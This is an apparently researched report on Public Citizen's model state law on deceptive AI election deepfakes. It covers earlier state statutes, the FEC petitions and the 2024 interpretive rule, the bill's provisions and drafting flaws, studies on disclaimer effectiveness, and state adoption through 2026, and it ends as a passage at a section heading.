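# Public Citizen's model state law on deceptive AI deepfakes in elections

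## The first state laws and the petition to the Federal Election Commission, 2019 to 2024

Public Citizen is a consumer advocacy group in Washington, D.C., founded by Ralph Nader in 1971. It lobbies, sues and publishes research on subjects from drug safety to campaign finance. Since 2023 it has offered state legislators a model bill on deepfakes in elections. A model bill has no legal force of its own; it is a draft law that an outside organisation writes for legislators to introduce as it stands or adapt.

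An election deepfake is a realistic but false image, audio clip or video, made or altered with AI or other digital tools, that shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not. States have regulated these deepfakes in two ways. A disclaimer law permits an election deepfake if it carries a disclaimer, a statement within the image, audio or video that it has been manipulated or was generated with AI. An outright ban forbids certain election deepfakes even with a disclaimer. Public Citizen's model bill takes the disclaimer approach, and its wording draws heavily on earlier statutes.

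### Five states before 2024

Five states legislated before 2024, and they disagreed from the start about whether a label should be enough.

| Law | Period before an election | What it restricts | Does a disclaimer make it lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 751 (2019) | 30 days | Deepfake videos made to deceive, and meant to injure a candidate or influence the result | No |
| California AB 730 (2019) | 60 days | Materially deceptive images, audio and video of a candidate | Yes |
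| Washington SB 5152 (2023) | 60 days | Synthetic media of a candidate in election advertising | Yes |
| Minnesota HF 1370 (2023) | 90 days | Deepfakes spread without the depicted person's consent, to injure a candidate or influence the result | No |
| Michigan HB 5144 (2023) | 90 days | Materially deceptive media meant to harm a candidate and deceive voters | Yes |

Texas made deceptive election deepfakes a crime, but its law covered only video, so an audio recording of a cloned voice fell outside it. California let the depicted candidate sue for an injunction or damages. An older California rule already required a notice on campaign material that pasted a candidate's picture into a photograph, so the idea of using labels to remedy fakes predates generative AI. When federal election commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024) surveyed the state laws in *Statement of Commissioners Dara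 Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, they cited Texas for its prohibition and California for its disclaimer requirement.

The model bill most closely resembles Washington's law, which defines "synthetic media" as a recording manipulated using "generative adversarial network techniques or other digital technology" to create a "realistic but false" result. The model bill appears to take the defined term and both phrases from that law. The first phrase is the stronger evidence of borrowing. A generative adversarial network trains two neural networks against each other, one to make fakes and the other to detect them. By 2023, newer methods had largely displaced it for making images, so someone drafting from scratch that year would have had little reason to name it.

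California's AB 730 used the test of whether a fake would give a reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" from the original. Washington adopted that test, so the same test in the model bill could have come from California directly or through Washington. The model bill's basic structure also appears to come from California. Both AB 730 and the model bill prohibit fakes for a fixed number of days before an election at which the candidate is on the ballot, and both exempt media that carry a set sentence. California's sentence states that the item "has been manipulated", and the model bill adds a reference to AI.

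Public Citizen probably took the 90-day period from Minnesota's law, along with holding distributors responsible for what they knew or should have known. Unlike that law, the model does not ban deepfakes that carry a label. Michigan is an unlikely source because its governor signed HB 5144 at the end of November 2023, and Public Citizen (2023) had told the Federal Election Commission in a comment by 11 October that it had proposed a model state law. In the same comment, it called the California and Washington statutes good models for regulation.

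### Two petitions to the Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces federal campaign finance law. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and important decisions require four votes. Public Citizen petitioned the FEC because the agency could reinterpret an existing law without Congress having to pass a new one.

Public Citizen filed its *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against “Fraudulent Misrepresentation” Applies* (2023) with the Federal Election Commission on 16 May 2023. Its president, Robert Weissman, and its lobbyist, Craig Holman, asked the agency to specify that an existing offence, in 52 U.S.C. 30124, covers deliberately deceptive AI campaign ads. They worried most about a fake that goes viral just before an election, when voters have no time to find out that it is false.

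The Commission first voted only on whether to invite public comment. Agency staff noted in the draft notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (FEC, 2023), that such notices do not address the merits of a petition. The motion nevertheless failed 3-3 on 22 June, in a meeting that lasted ten minutes, according to the *Minutes of an Open Meeting of the Federal Election Commission* (FEC, 2023). The Democrats Shana Broussard, Dara Lindenbaum and Ellen Weintraub voted for it, and the Republicans Sean Cooksey, Allen Dickerson and James "Trey" Trainor voted against. Gersony (2023) reported in *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content* that Dickerson said the agency's jurisdiction reached only campaigns that pose as acting for someone else, and that the Commission had asked Congress to widen it. She also reported that one Democrat shared the doubts about authority,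 so the commissioners were less divided than the party-line vote suggested. Weissman responded in a Public Citizen statement that the failure made it more urgent for Congress and the states to act.

Public Citizen (2023) filed again on 13 July, under nearly the same title. Commissioners had complained that the first petition named no regulation to amend, so the second named one, 11 C.F.R. 110.16. It also explained why a deepfake should count as speaking "for" its victim. Unlike the May petition, it conceded that a deepfake with a sufficiently prominent disclaimer would not break the law, because nobody would be deceived, and that parody would be safe for the same reason. On 10 August the Commission voted 6-0, on a motion by Dickerson, to take comments for 60 days, according to the FEC's August minutes. It received more than 2,000.

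### Does a deepfake speak "for" its victim?

The statute prohibits two kinds of fraudulent misrepresentation. Paragraph (a) bars candidates for federal office and their employees and agents from fraudulently misrepresenting themselves as speaking, writing or acting "for or on behalf of" another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Paragraph (b) bars anyone from posing as a candidate or party to raise money.

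Congress wrote the original prohibition in 1974, after Watergate. During the 1972 Democratic primaries, Donald Segretti, a saboteur paid from Richard Nixon's campaign funds, had circulated a forged letter on the stationery of Senator Edmund Muskie's campaign. It accused two of Muskie's rivals, Hubert Humphrey and Henry Jackson, of sexual misconduct. The letter also hurt Muskie, who seemed to have sent it.

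A forged letter fits the statute easily, since the forger writes as though he were the Muskie campaign. A deepfake is harder to fit. In an example from Public Citizen's comment of October 2023, candidate Jones posts, on Jones's own social media feed, a fake video of candidate Smith saying that the sun revolves around the earth. Jones has put words in Smith's mouth, but it is less clear whether Jones has claimed to speak for Smith.

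Public Citizen argued that the statute covered deepfakes, using a test from Lee Goodman, a former Republican commissioner who had published a fairly narrow reading of it in 2018. Goodman looked first for a misrepresentation of who is speaking. If Jones makes a deepfake of Smith, Smith appears to be speaking, but the real speaker is Jones. Goodman then asked whether a notice had cleared up the confusion. A line naming the sponsor ordinarily does so, but viewers who read "paid for by Jones" would still believe that Smith had said the words. Only a statement that the video is fake would help. Goodman also required that a reasonable person would believe the message, which is true of good deepfakes, and that the maker intended to deceive. Public Citizen thought intent could normally be presumed, though a person who had taken reasonable care and passed on a fake in good faith could rebut the presumption.

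*Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition*, issued in September 2024, gives the fullest version of the opposing case. Cooksey argues that the offence is pretending to have another campaign's authority, and that inventing an opponent's words is closer to defamation, a matter for state courts. Earlier Commission decisions supported this distinction. The Commission had proceeded against the campaign of Matta Tuchman, a Republican House candidate, over a letter attacking her Democratic opponent on the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats, with the true sender in tiny print on the back flap of the envelope. It had found no violation in a website that damaged a candidate named Aanestad, because nothing on the site suggested that Aanestad was behind it.

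The statute's wording somewhat favours Cooksey, because it covers people who misrepresent *themselves*, and Jones, posting under his own name, arguably does not. But the precedents do not settle the matter, since none of those Cooksey described involved voters who seemed to see and hear the victim speaking. The sponsor's name, which protected earlier advertisers, does little good in that situation.

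Cooksey also argued that Congress would not be debating bills to regulate deceptive AI ads if the Commission already had the power. This argument is weaker than he suggested, because the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, one of the bills he cited, would have applied to any person, while paragraph (a) covers only candidates and their agents. Congress could want the broader law however the Commission interpreted paragraph (a).

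Weissman and Cooksey also disagreed about whether a rule would be constitutional. Weissman argued that the First Amendment protects false speech but not fraud (Associated Press, 2023). Cooksey expected courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which a restriction on speech survives only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. He thought a rule would fail that test because milder options such as disclosure were available, though the July petition had already exempted deepfakes that disclosed what they were. He also objected that the agency had no technical expertise and had seen very little AI in federal campaigns. Faked pictures were not new, he argued, and his example was a composite photograph of Senator Millard Tydings with a Communist leader, which Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated in 1950. The example fits poorly with his case for restraint, because Tydings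 lost his seat even though people quickly recognised the picture as a fake.

### The interpretive rule of September 2024

The Commission had two draft notices of disposition before it when it decided. The agenda for the FEC's *September 19, 2024 open meeting* (2024) lists one from the three Republicans, dated August, and another from Broussard, Dickerson, Lindenbaum and Trainor, dated 10 September. The same four also sponsored a short interpretive rule, a statement of how an agency reads a law.

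The Commission adopted the interpretive rule and a notice declining to start a rulemaking. The FEC's press release (2024) confirmed both approvals but gave no vote counts. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) reported a 5-1 vote on the interpretive rule, with only Weintraub opposed. Torchinsky and Roberts (2024), whose law firm had filed a comment questioning the petition's reading of the statute, gave the vote as 5-1 for both documents in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. They also wrote that the Commission had refused a rulemaking in an earlier 3-1 vote, with two abstentions. Three votes are one short of the four the Commission needs, so the earlier vote was more likely a failed attempt to pass the Republicans' own draft.

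The rule, FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), calls the statute "technology neutral," meaning that a person can commit the fraud with AI, a forged signature or any other means. The legal test is still whether the person fraudulently claims to act for another candidate or party. The rule does not bind the Commission or the public. In the companion notice, FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the agency promised to apply the statute to particular technologies case by case.

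The commissioners viewed the rule differently. Lindenbaum and Broussard thought it gave useful clarity before the November election, but called it "a small piece of the puzzle" and looked to Congress and the states for more. They also doubted that a rogue actor would obey a disclaimer requirement. Cooksey stressed that the rule made nothing new illegal. Weintraub was alarmed by the spread of deepfakes and argued that the Commission could have had a real rule in place before the election if it had acted faster, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024).

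Public Citizen had attacked the draft before the vote in *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, where Weissman called it an answer to "a question that was never in doubt". This seems right, because nobody at the Commission had argued that using software exempts a forger from the statute. The dispute was over whether faking an opponent's words amounts to speaking for that opponent. The rule leaves that question open. Weissman took some comfort from this and said Public Citizen would file complaints when suitable examples appeared.

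Other gaps would have remained even if the petition had succeeded. Paragraph (a) binds only federal candidates and their agents. It does not cover independent political committees, nonprofit groups, foreign governments or private individuals acting on their own, and Public Citizen had conceded that a rule could do nothing about outside groups. The paragraph also does not protect candidates for governor, state legislature or mayor from one another. The interpretive rule requires no disclaimer. Federal law already required many political ads to name their sponsor, but as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) noted, it did not require them to disclose the use of AI.

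### A Commission without a quorum

The Commission cannot enforce the law case by case without a quorum, which it lost within eight months. Cooksey resigned in January 2025, President Trump fired Weintraub in February, and Dickerson left that spring, leaving three members, as the Washington Examiner's *Most FEC work on pause without a quorum* reported. Since 1 May 2025 the agency has been unable to investigate, fine, write rules or issue formal legal guidance, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). Trainor left later in 2025, and only Broussard and Lindenbaum remained.

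The Commission therefore could not have ruled on a complaint about an election deepfake at any time during the 2026 midterm campaign. Cooksey stated that it had considered no enforcement matter involving AI by September 2024, and no finding on a deepfake is known from the months between his statement and the loss of the quorum. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the backlog had passed 300 enforcement matters by December 2026, and that roughly a third of them were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

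The Senate was due to vote on 7 December 2026 on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. Their confirmation would bring the Commission to four members, two Republicans and two Democrats. Because the Commission would still need four votes to act, all four members would have to agree to find that a deepfake broke the law.

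## What the model bill says and how its text changed

Public Citizen had drafted some version of the model bill by October 2023, when it told the Federal Election Commission about a model state law. It seems to have put the text on its website a little later. When it announced a tracker of state deepfake bills on 20 November 2023, it did not mention a model, but on 22 January 2024 it announced that it had produced "a suggested model law". The identification number of the model bill's web page falls between those of the two announcements, so staff probably created the page between those dates. The oldest known copy of the full text dates from May 2024, but Public Citizen (2024) recommended the disclaimer clause, word for word, to an Oregon legislative committee on 29 February 2024.

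Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* has fewer than a thousand words, in six subdivisions lettered (a) to (f). In its *Model Artificial Intelligence Legislation for State Lawmakers*, the group offers to help legislators tailor its drafts to their states.

### What counts as a deceptive and fraudulent deepfake

Subdivision (a) defines "synthetic media" as a "realistic but false" image, audio recording or video recording of a person's appearance, speech or conduct that someone has created or intentionally manipulated with digital technology. The technology need not be AI. The definition also covers images altered with photo-editing software and genuine recordings slowed down until the speaker sounds drunk. It does not cover written text, such as the forged Muskie letter of 1972.

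Subdivision (b) defines a narrower category, the "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake", which must depict a candidate or political party and be intended either to injure the reputation of that candidate or party or to "otherwise deceive a voter". The second kind of intent matters because candidates also make deepfakes of themselves. Public Citizen's Oregon testimony described candidates in Argentina and Turkey making flattering deepfakes of themselves and damaging ones of their opponents during elections. A candidate who fakes a video of herself speaking fluent Spanish, for example, intends to deceive voters without injuring anyone's reputation.

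The media must also meet one of two tests. The first, suited to fabricated clips, is whether a reasonable person would believe it shows a real individual saying or doing something they never said or did. The second, suited to edited versions of genuine recordings, is whether a reasonable person would get a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" from it than from the unaltered original. The word "fundamentally" allows ordinary touch-ups, such as removing background noise.

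Intent is likely to be the hardest of these elements to prove. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) makes this point about state laws with similar requirements, citing Spencer Pratt, a California candidate who shared unlabelled AI videos of himself and his opponents. California law required a label only if he intended to harm a candidate or deceive voters. A campaign accused under the model bill could likewise say that it only wanted to amuse people.

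### The prohibition and the disclaimer

Subdivision (c) prohibits any "person, corporation, committee, or other entity" from distributing a deceptive and fraudulent deepfake within 90 days of an election if they know, or should have known, that it is one. This covers the outside groups and private individuals that the federal statute on fraudulent misrepresentation does not. The bill does not prohibit creating a deepfake, so a studio that makes one and never releases it does not violate it. For a candidate who runs in an early June primary and an early November general election, the two 90-day periods together cover about half the year.

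"Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a distributor can break the law without realising that the clip is fake, if a reasonably careful person would have realised it. The intent requirement in subdivision (b) seems to apply to whoever made the deepfake, since it is part of the definition of the media. On that reading, someone who shares a fake without meaning to harm anyone could still be liable for carelessness.

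Subdivision (d) lifts the prohibition if the media carries the sentence "This _____ has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence." The distributor fills the blank with "image", "video" or "audio". In a video, the text must stay on screen throughout. In an audio-only recording, a voice must read the sentence clearly at the beginning and the end and, if the recording lasts more than two minutes, at least every two minutes in between. A video needs no spoken disclaimer, so a person who listens to it without watching may never learn that it is fake.

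Public Citizen (2025) defended this approach in testimony on a similar proposal in Maine. It called the proposal "a transparency measure and not a restriction on the content of speech", because campaigns could still use deepfakes meant to cause harm as long as they informed voters. This argument depends on the disclaimer informing voters, but the model bill's wording is rather vague. Viewers would learn from it that the video was manipulated or generated, but not that the candidate never said the words. They might suppose that the campaign had used AI to clean up the sound.

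The disclaimer can also be inaccurate. A campaign that slows down an opponent's speech with ordinary editing software has made synthetic media under the bill, and the only disclaimer that protects it mentions AI. California's 2019 wording avoided this problem because it did not mention AI.

### Penalties and exemptions

Subdivision (e) allows a candidate depicted in an unlawful deepfake to seek an injunction (a court order to stop its publication) or other equitable relief. It does not provide for damages. It also does not let a political party sue, although subdivisions (b) and (c) protect parties as well as candidates.

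The state's election enforcement agency can also impose a fine of up to $1,000. The maximum rises to $5,000 if the violator intended to cause violence or bodily harm, and to $10,000 if the violator was convicted under the same law within the previous five years. These are small sums in political advertising. FiftyPlusOne reported that in June 2026 one group announced a six-figure airtime purchase in Texas for an AI-generated ad about the Democrat James Talarico. The fine would be a stronger deterrent if every broadcast counted as a separate violation, but the text leaves that open. A candidate with an election a few weeks away would probably benefit more from the injunction than from the fine.

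Several exemptions follow:

- Radio and television stations, including cable and satellite operators, may show a deepfake in genuine news coverage if they make clear that there are questions about its authenticity.
- The same companies may run a deepfake as a paid ad if they have made a good-faith effort to establish that it is not one. They are also exempt where federal law obliges them to carry a candidate's ads.
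- Newspapers, magazines and websites that routinely carry news and commentary may publish a deepfake if they clearly state that it does not accurately represent what the candidate said or did.
- Satire and parody are exempt without any label, but the bill defines neither.

Subdivision (f) is a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down part of it. The disclaimer is an exception to the prohibition, so if a court struck down all of subdivision (d) and enforced the rest, a disclaimer law would become an outright ban. A court might well decline to do that, on the ground that the legislature never meant to pass a ban.

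### A fake confession, 40 and 100 days before the vote

Suppose Smith and Jones are running for a state senate seat in an election on 3 November. On 24 September, 40 days before the vote, Jones's campaign posts a 30-second AI-generated video in which Smith appears to confess to taking a bribe, though Smith never made such a confession.

The video is synthetic media because the campaign used digital technology to make a realistic but false recording. It is also a deceptive and fraudulent deepfake because the campaign meant to injure Smith's reputation and a reasonable person would believe that Smith had confessed. Since the campaign knows this and the date falls within the 90 days, the video is unlawful unless it carries a disclaimer. Smith can ask a court to order the campaign to take it down, and the election agency can fine the campaign up to $1,000 for a first violation.

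Now suppose the same video displays the words "This video has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" in readable type for all 30 seconds. The campaign has complied with the model bill, even though the confession is still false and the campaign still wants voters to think badly of Smith. Smith would have to rely on other law, such as defamation.

If the campaign posts the video on 26 July, 100 days before the vote, it needs no disclaimer. The 90-day period begins on 5 August. Anyone who reposts the video after that date distributes it within the period and is liable if they know or should have known what it is. It is less clear whether the campaign breaks the law by leaving its July post online, since "distribute" could mean posting the video or keeping it available.

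If Jones's campaign releases audio instead, such as a five-minute fake phone call, the disclaimer has to be read at the start, at around the two-minute and four-minute marks, and at the end. Each reading takes about four seconds, so the four readings take up roughly 5% of the recording. A 30-second radio ad needs two readings, which would fill more than a quarter of it. Somebody could cut a 90-second excerpt from between two readings of the longer recording and share it with no disclaimer, though that person would then be distributing an unlabelled deepfake.

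### Problems in the drafting

The model bill's wording is inconsistent in places, probably because Public Citizen assembled it from several state laws. The exemptions refer to "materially deceptive audio or visual media", which the bill never defines. The phrase appears to come from California's statute, where "materially deceptive" is the main term. A court would most likely read it as another name for a deceptive and fraudulent deepfake, since the exemption for publications describes such media as "prohibited by this section". A legislator could remove the doubt by using one term throughout.

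The word "convictions" is a bigger problem. The $10,000 fine applies only to someone with a prior conviction under the law, but the penalties are civil, and a civil agency does not convict anyone. Read literally, the highest fine could never apply. The word may have been carried over from Minnesota's criminal code, since a higher penalty for prior convictions makes sense in a criminal statute. The heading of the model bill's penalty clause, "Use of deceptive and fraudulent deep fake to influence an election", closely follows the title of a section in that code, which a list of state laws in the Montana Legislature's *Regulating AI Elections Examples Memo Attachments* gives as "use of deep fake technology to influence an election".

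It is also unclear whether the bill protects federal candidates. Subdivision (c) covers deepfakes of a candidate or party "on the state or local ballot". US Senate candidates appear on ballots that the state administers, so the phrase could include them. It could equally mean only candidates for state and local office, which would fit with Public Citizen's attempt to address federal races through the Federal Election Commission. On the narrower reading, the state law would not cover deepfakes of congressional candidates, and Public Citizen failed to obtain the federal disclaimer rule that would have covered them.

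*In Support of S. 23*, Public Citizen's February 2025 slides for Vermont legislators, describes two protections that are more generous than those in the model bill. According to the slides, Vermont's bill covered only people who "knowingly circulate" a deepfake, not those who repost one unknowingly. It also protected platforms that make a good-faith effort to prevent deepfakes. The slides concern Vermont's bill, whose wording could differ from the model's, but they would mislead a legislator who used them as a guide to the model.

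The model bill protects an unknowing reposter only if a reasonable person would also have failed to spot the fake. Its good-faith exemption covers only broadcasters, cable companies and satellite companies. A social media company might claim the separate exemption for websites that carry news and commentary, but it would then have to state clearly that the video misrepresents the candidate. Otherwise it would have to argue that it neither knew nor should have known about the deepfake, or rely on Section 230, the federal statute that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post.

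### The revised rule on the size of the disclaimer

Public Citizen has changed the bill's text at least once. The copy stored in November 2025 required the disclaimer on an image or video to be easy for the average viewer to read and at least as large as any other text shown. If there was no other text, the disclaimer only had to be easy to read. By August 2026 Public Citizen had removed the size comparison and kept only the readability requirement. The rest of the bill, including its drafting problems, stayed the same. Public Citizen has not given a reason for the change.

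If Jones's video opened with "SMITH CONFESSES" in letters a third of the height of the screen, the earlier version required a ten-word disclaimer in letters just as tall, which would barely fit. Under the current version, the campaign can put the disclaimer in a line at the bottom. The earlier rule was burdensome but easy to check. The current one is open to dispute over what the average viewer can read, and on what screen, since text that is clear on a television may be tiny on a phone. It is also hard to reconcile with the Vermont slides, in which Public Citizen had insisted that disclaimers be "very clear and prominent", because text can be readable without being prominent.

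### How well disclaimers work

Experiments suggest that labels reduce the influence of deepfakes but do not remove it, and that the size of the reduction depends on the label's wording. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image, either without a label or with one of several labels, and later rated how much they believed the post's claim. In the first experiment, labeling the image as AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. Labeling it as "altered, manipulated, or fabricated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations.

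The model bill's disclaimer uses both "manipulated" and "generated by artificial intelligence", a combination that Wittenberg and colleagues did not test. It may do better than a plain AI label, though viewers can choose the milder meaning because the two terms are joined by "or". In the second experiment, a label that disclosed the use of AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Legislators who want a more effective disclaimer might add such a warning. Labels had less effect on participants' stated willingness to share the posts, which fell across all labels by 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. Labels that only disclosed the use of AI made little difference to sharing.

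*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes a study closer to the case of Smith's confession. The researchers made a 60-second deepfake in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits to taking a bribe. In their second experiment, 275 Americans watched either the deepfake or another version of the scene, some of them after a warning. The results for the deepfake, and for a control video in which noise drowned out the incriminating words, were as follows.

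| What participants saw | Judged the official guilty because of the video |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 32 of 37 (86.5%) |
| Deepfake, after a warning that this video was a deepfake | 16 of 34 (47.1%) |
| Control video, no warning | 5 of 48 (10.4%) |

The warning therefore removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. The rest did not come only from people who doubted the warning. Of 47 people who were warned, either about this video or about deepfakes in general, and then said they thought the video was fake, 21 still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty.

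These figures warrant caution. The groups were small, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting may have affected how people treated the video as evidence. Participants knew almost nothing about the official beyond the fake confession, whereas voters often know something about a real candidate. The warning also appeared before the video with an explanation of what deepfakes are, while the model bill's disclaimer stays on screen throughout and includes no explanation.

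Larger experiments have since found the same pattern. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested 1,250 people in Britain in each of two experiments. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a supposed witness who accused a fictional local politician of being the driver. A warning reduced the politician's perceived guilt, but participants who received it still thought him guiltier than those who had seen no video did. In the second experiment, the warning combined with an introduction describing the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. The model bill would not have required a disclaimer on this deepfake, because it depicts the witness and not the candidate. A campaign could therefore avoid the requirement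 by making a deepfake of an invented accuser that doesn't depict its opponent.

Disclaimers can also make people doubt honest material. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes research by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, whose members have an interest in avoiding such labels. The researchers made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions, and showed each with and without a disclaimer almost identical to the model bill's. Approval fell sharply when the disclaimer appeared, even on the ad made without AI. The model bill does not require a label on such ads, but a cautious campaign might add one.

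The researchers also found that viewers trusted the ad less when the disclaimer was in larger type, and that many did not notice the disclaimer in smaller type. If viewers react similarly to deepfakes, Public Citizen's revision has probably made the disclaimer less effective, because a campaign that must label a deepfake will want the smallest type it can defend as readable.

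## Which states passed such laws, and how they worked in the 2026 elections

Five states had election deepfake laws by the end of 2023. Another 28 passed their first between January 2024 and June 2026, more than half of them in the presidential election year of 2024. The dates below come from Public Citizen's *Tracker* as of 21 October 2026.

| Year of first law | States | Running total |
|---|---|---|
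| 2019 to 2023 | California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas, Washington | 5 |
| 2024 | Alabama, Arizona, Colorado, Delaware, Florida, Hawaii, Idaho, Indiana, Massachusetts, Mississippi, New Hampshire, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Utah, Wisconsin | 21 |
| 2025 | Kentucky, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, South Dakota | 28 |
| 2026 | Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee, Vermont | 33 |

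### Why the counts differ

Press coverage usually says 31 states have such laws, based on a June 2026 count by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) divides the 31 into 28 states that require disclosures and three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) that prohibit certain election deepfakes even with a label. Curi and Deehan's *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (2026) also drew on NCSL but reported only 29 states with laws in effect, because courts had struck down California's and Hawaii's. Both counts can be right if the 28 include California and Hawaii, which would leave 26 disclosure laws and three bans in effect.

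Public Citizen's tracker marks bills as enacted in 33 states, two more than NCSL counted in June. The tracker still includes Hawaii's law, which it notes was "Struck down", and a Massachusetts law that passed in November 2024 and expired the following February. NCSL also counts Hawaii, so Massachusetts explains only one of the two additional states. The other may be a state that acted too late for the June count, possibly Louisiana, or one whose law NCSL classifies differently.

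Public Citizen has counted states inconsistently. In May 2025, it announced in *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* that Montana had become the 25th state to pass such a law, a total that included Massachusetts, where the law had already expired. A year later the group's count was 30, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*. The tracker's dates give that figure only if Hawaii and Massachusetts are left out. Seven states passed their first such law between the two counts, although the total rose by only five.

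Analysts also disagree about which laws are bans. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states with election deepfake laws but lists Oregon as a fourth state with an outright ban, while NCSL counts only three.

### How much the laws owe to the model bill

Public Citizen has claimed much of the credit for these laws. Public Citizen (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that its model legislation "has assisted several state legislatures" but did not name them. In an email to supporters, it said that 15 states had passed laws with "Public Citizen leading the way". That total probably included the five states that acted before 2024.

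Public Citizen's staff testified for bills in Colorado, Oregon, Vermont, Maine and Maryland, all of which became law or had a companion bill that did. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen also gave a presentation on deepfakes to the Alaska Senate State Affairs Committee (2025), but Alaska's legislators later removed the election deepfake provision from the bill that passed. Testimony is weak evidence of influence on a law's wording, because witnesses usually comment on bills already drafted.

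The best evidence that the model bill influenced state law comes from Montana. In March 2024 a legislative committee there asked its staff for sample definitions of "deepfake". The staff paper, *Use of AI in Elections* (Power, 2024), reproduced the model bill's two definitions in full, followed by examples from other states. By August the committee had a draft bill, *PD 20* (Power, 2024), that defined a deepfake in almost exactly the model's words. Both the model and the draft require that the maker meant to damage the reputation of a candidate or party or to "otherwise deceive a voter". The phrase "otherwise deceive a voter" appears in none of the other statutes and bills in the staff paper, and it is also in the enacted law.

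The committee's final report does not mention Public Citizen. According to *Election Security Study* (Power 2024), the draft took provisions from other states, "including New Mexico, Florida, and Colorado". The textual evidence is consistent with this, since the model supplied the definition but little else. Montana's disclaimer, enforcement and penalties all differ from the model's.

The evidence that Vermont's law drew on the model is circumstantial but fairly strong. Public Citizen presented slides to state senators in February 2025, and Beller also appeared before a House committee. The law uses the model's schedule of fines, its rules for spoken disclaimers and a close variant of its main term, "deceptive and fraudulent synthetic media".

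Similar wording is the only evidence that South Dakota's law drew on the model. The law uses the model's disclaimer sentence and requires its letters to be at least as large as any other text, as the model did before Public Citizen relaxed that rule. The drafters could have copied both from another state's law.

### Three state laws compared with the model

The table compares the model bill with Vermont's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2026), Montana's *SB 25* (2025) and South Dakota's *Senate Bill 164* (2025). All four exempt satire and parody and permit deepfakes that carry the required disclaimer.

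| | Model bill | Vermont S.23 | Montana SB 25 | South Dakota SB 164 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 90 days before an election | 90 days before an election | 60 days before voting starts | 90 days before an election |
| State of mind | Knew or should have known | Knew | Knew or should have known | Knew or reasonably should have known, and intended to injure a candidate |
| Who may seek a court order | Depicted candidate | Depicted candidate, state's attorneys, attorney general | Candidate or the candidate's party | Attorney general, injured candidate, depicted person |
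| Damages | No | No | Actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 fine | $15,000 fine | Two years in prison and a $5,000 fine, after a third finding | Class 1 misdemeanor |
| Paid broadcasters | Exempt after a good-faith check | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Platforms hosting other people's posts | No express exemption | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if their role is merely technical |

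Vermont's legislators fixed several of the model's weaknesses. Their disclaimer refers to "digital technology" instead of AI, so it remains accurate when someone uses ordinary editing software. It also states that the media shows "speech or conduct that did not occur". The higher fine for repeat offenders depends on prior "violations" rather than "convictions", so it can actually apply. The law also covers realistic fakes of people other than candidates if the fakes give voters materially false information to influence an election. A campaign that invented a witness to accuse its opponent would therefore probably have to label the fake in Vermont, though not under the model.

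Vermont is more lenient towards people who share deepfakes carelessly, because its law covers only those who know what they are distributing. South Dakota holds people who should have recognized a deepfake liable only if they also meant to injure a candidate, and it requires plaintiffs seeking damages to show by clear and convincing evidence that the person knowingly used a deepfake.

Montana's period starts 60 days before voting opens, so if voting opens 30 days before election day, it covers the same 90 days as the model's. The more important difference is who must comply. Montana's August 2024 draft applied to anyone who distributed a deepfake in election communications, but the enacted law applies to people and organisations "working in an official election capacity" that pay for or sponsor one. The law doesn't define that phrase. It probably doesn't cover a private individual who makes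 a deepfake and posts it for free, even if millions of people watch it.

Montana's law requires a disclaimer on video to fill at least 4% of the picture's height.

R Street's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* objects that enforcing these laws expands the government's role in policing political speech. It uses Montana as its example because the state combines civil penalties, injunctions and criminal prosecution. The objection applies less strongly to Public Citizen's model law, which has no criminal penalties but would still let an agency fine people over campaign material.

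### Maryland's ban and California's revision

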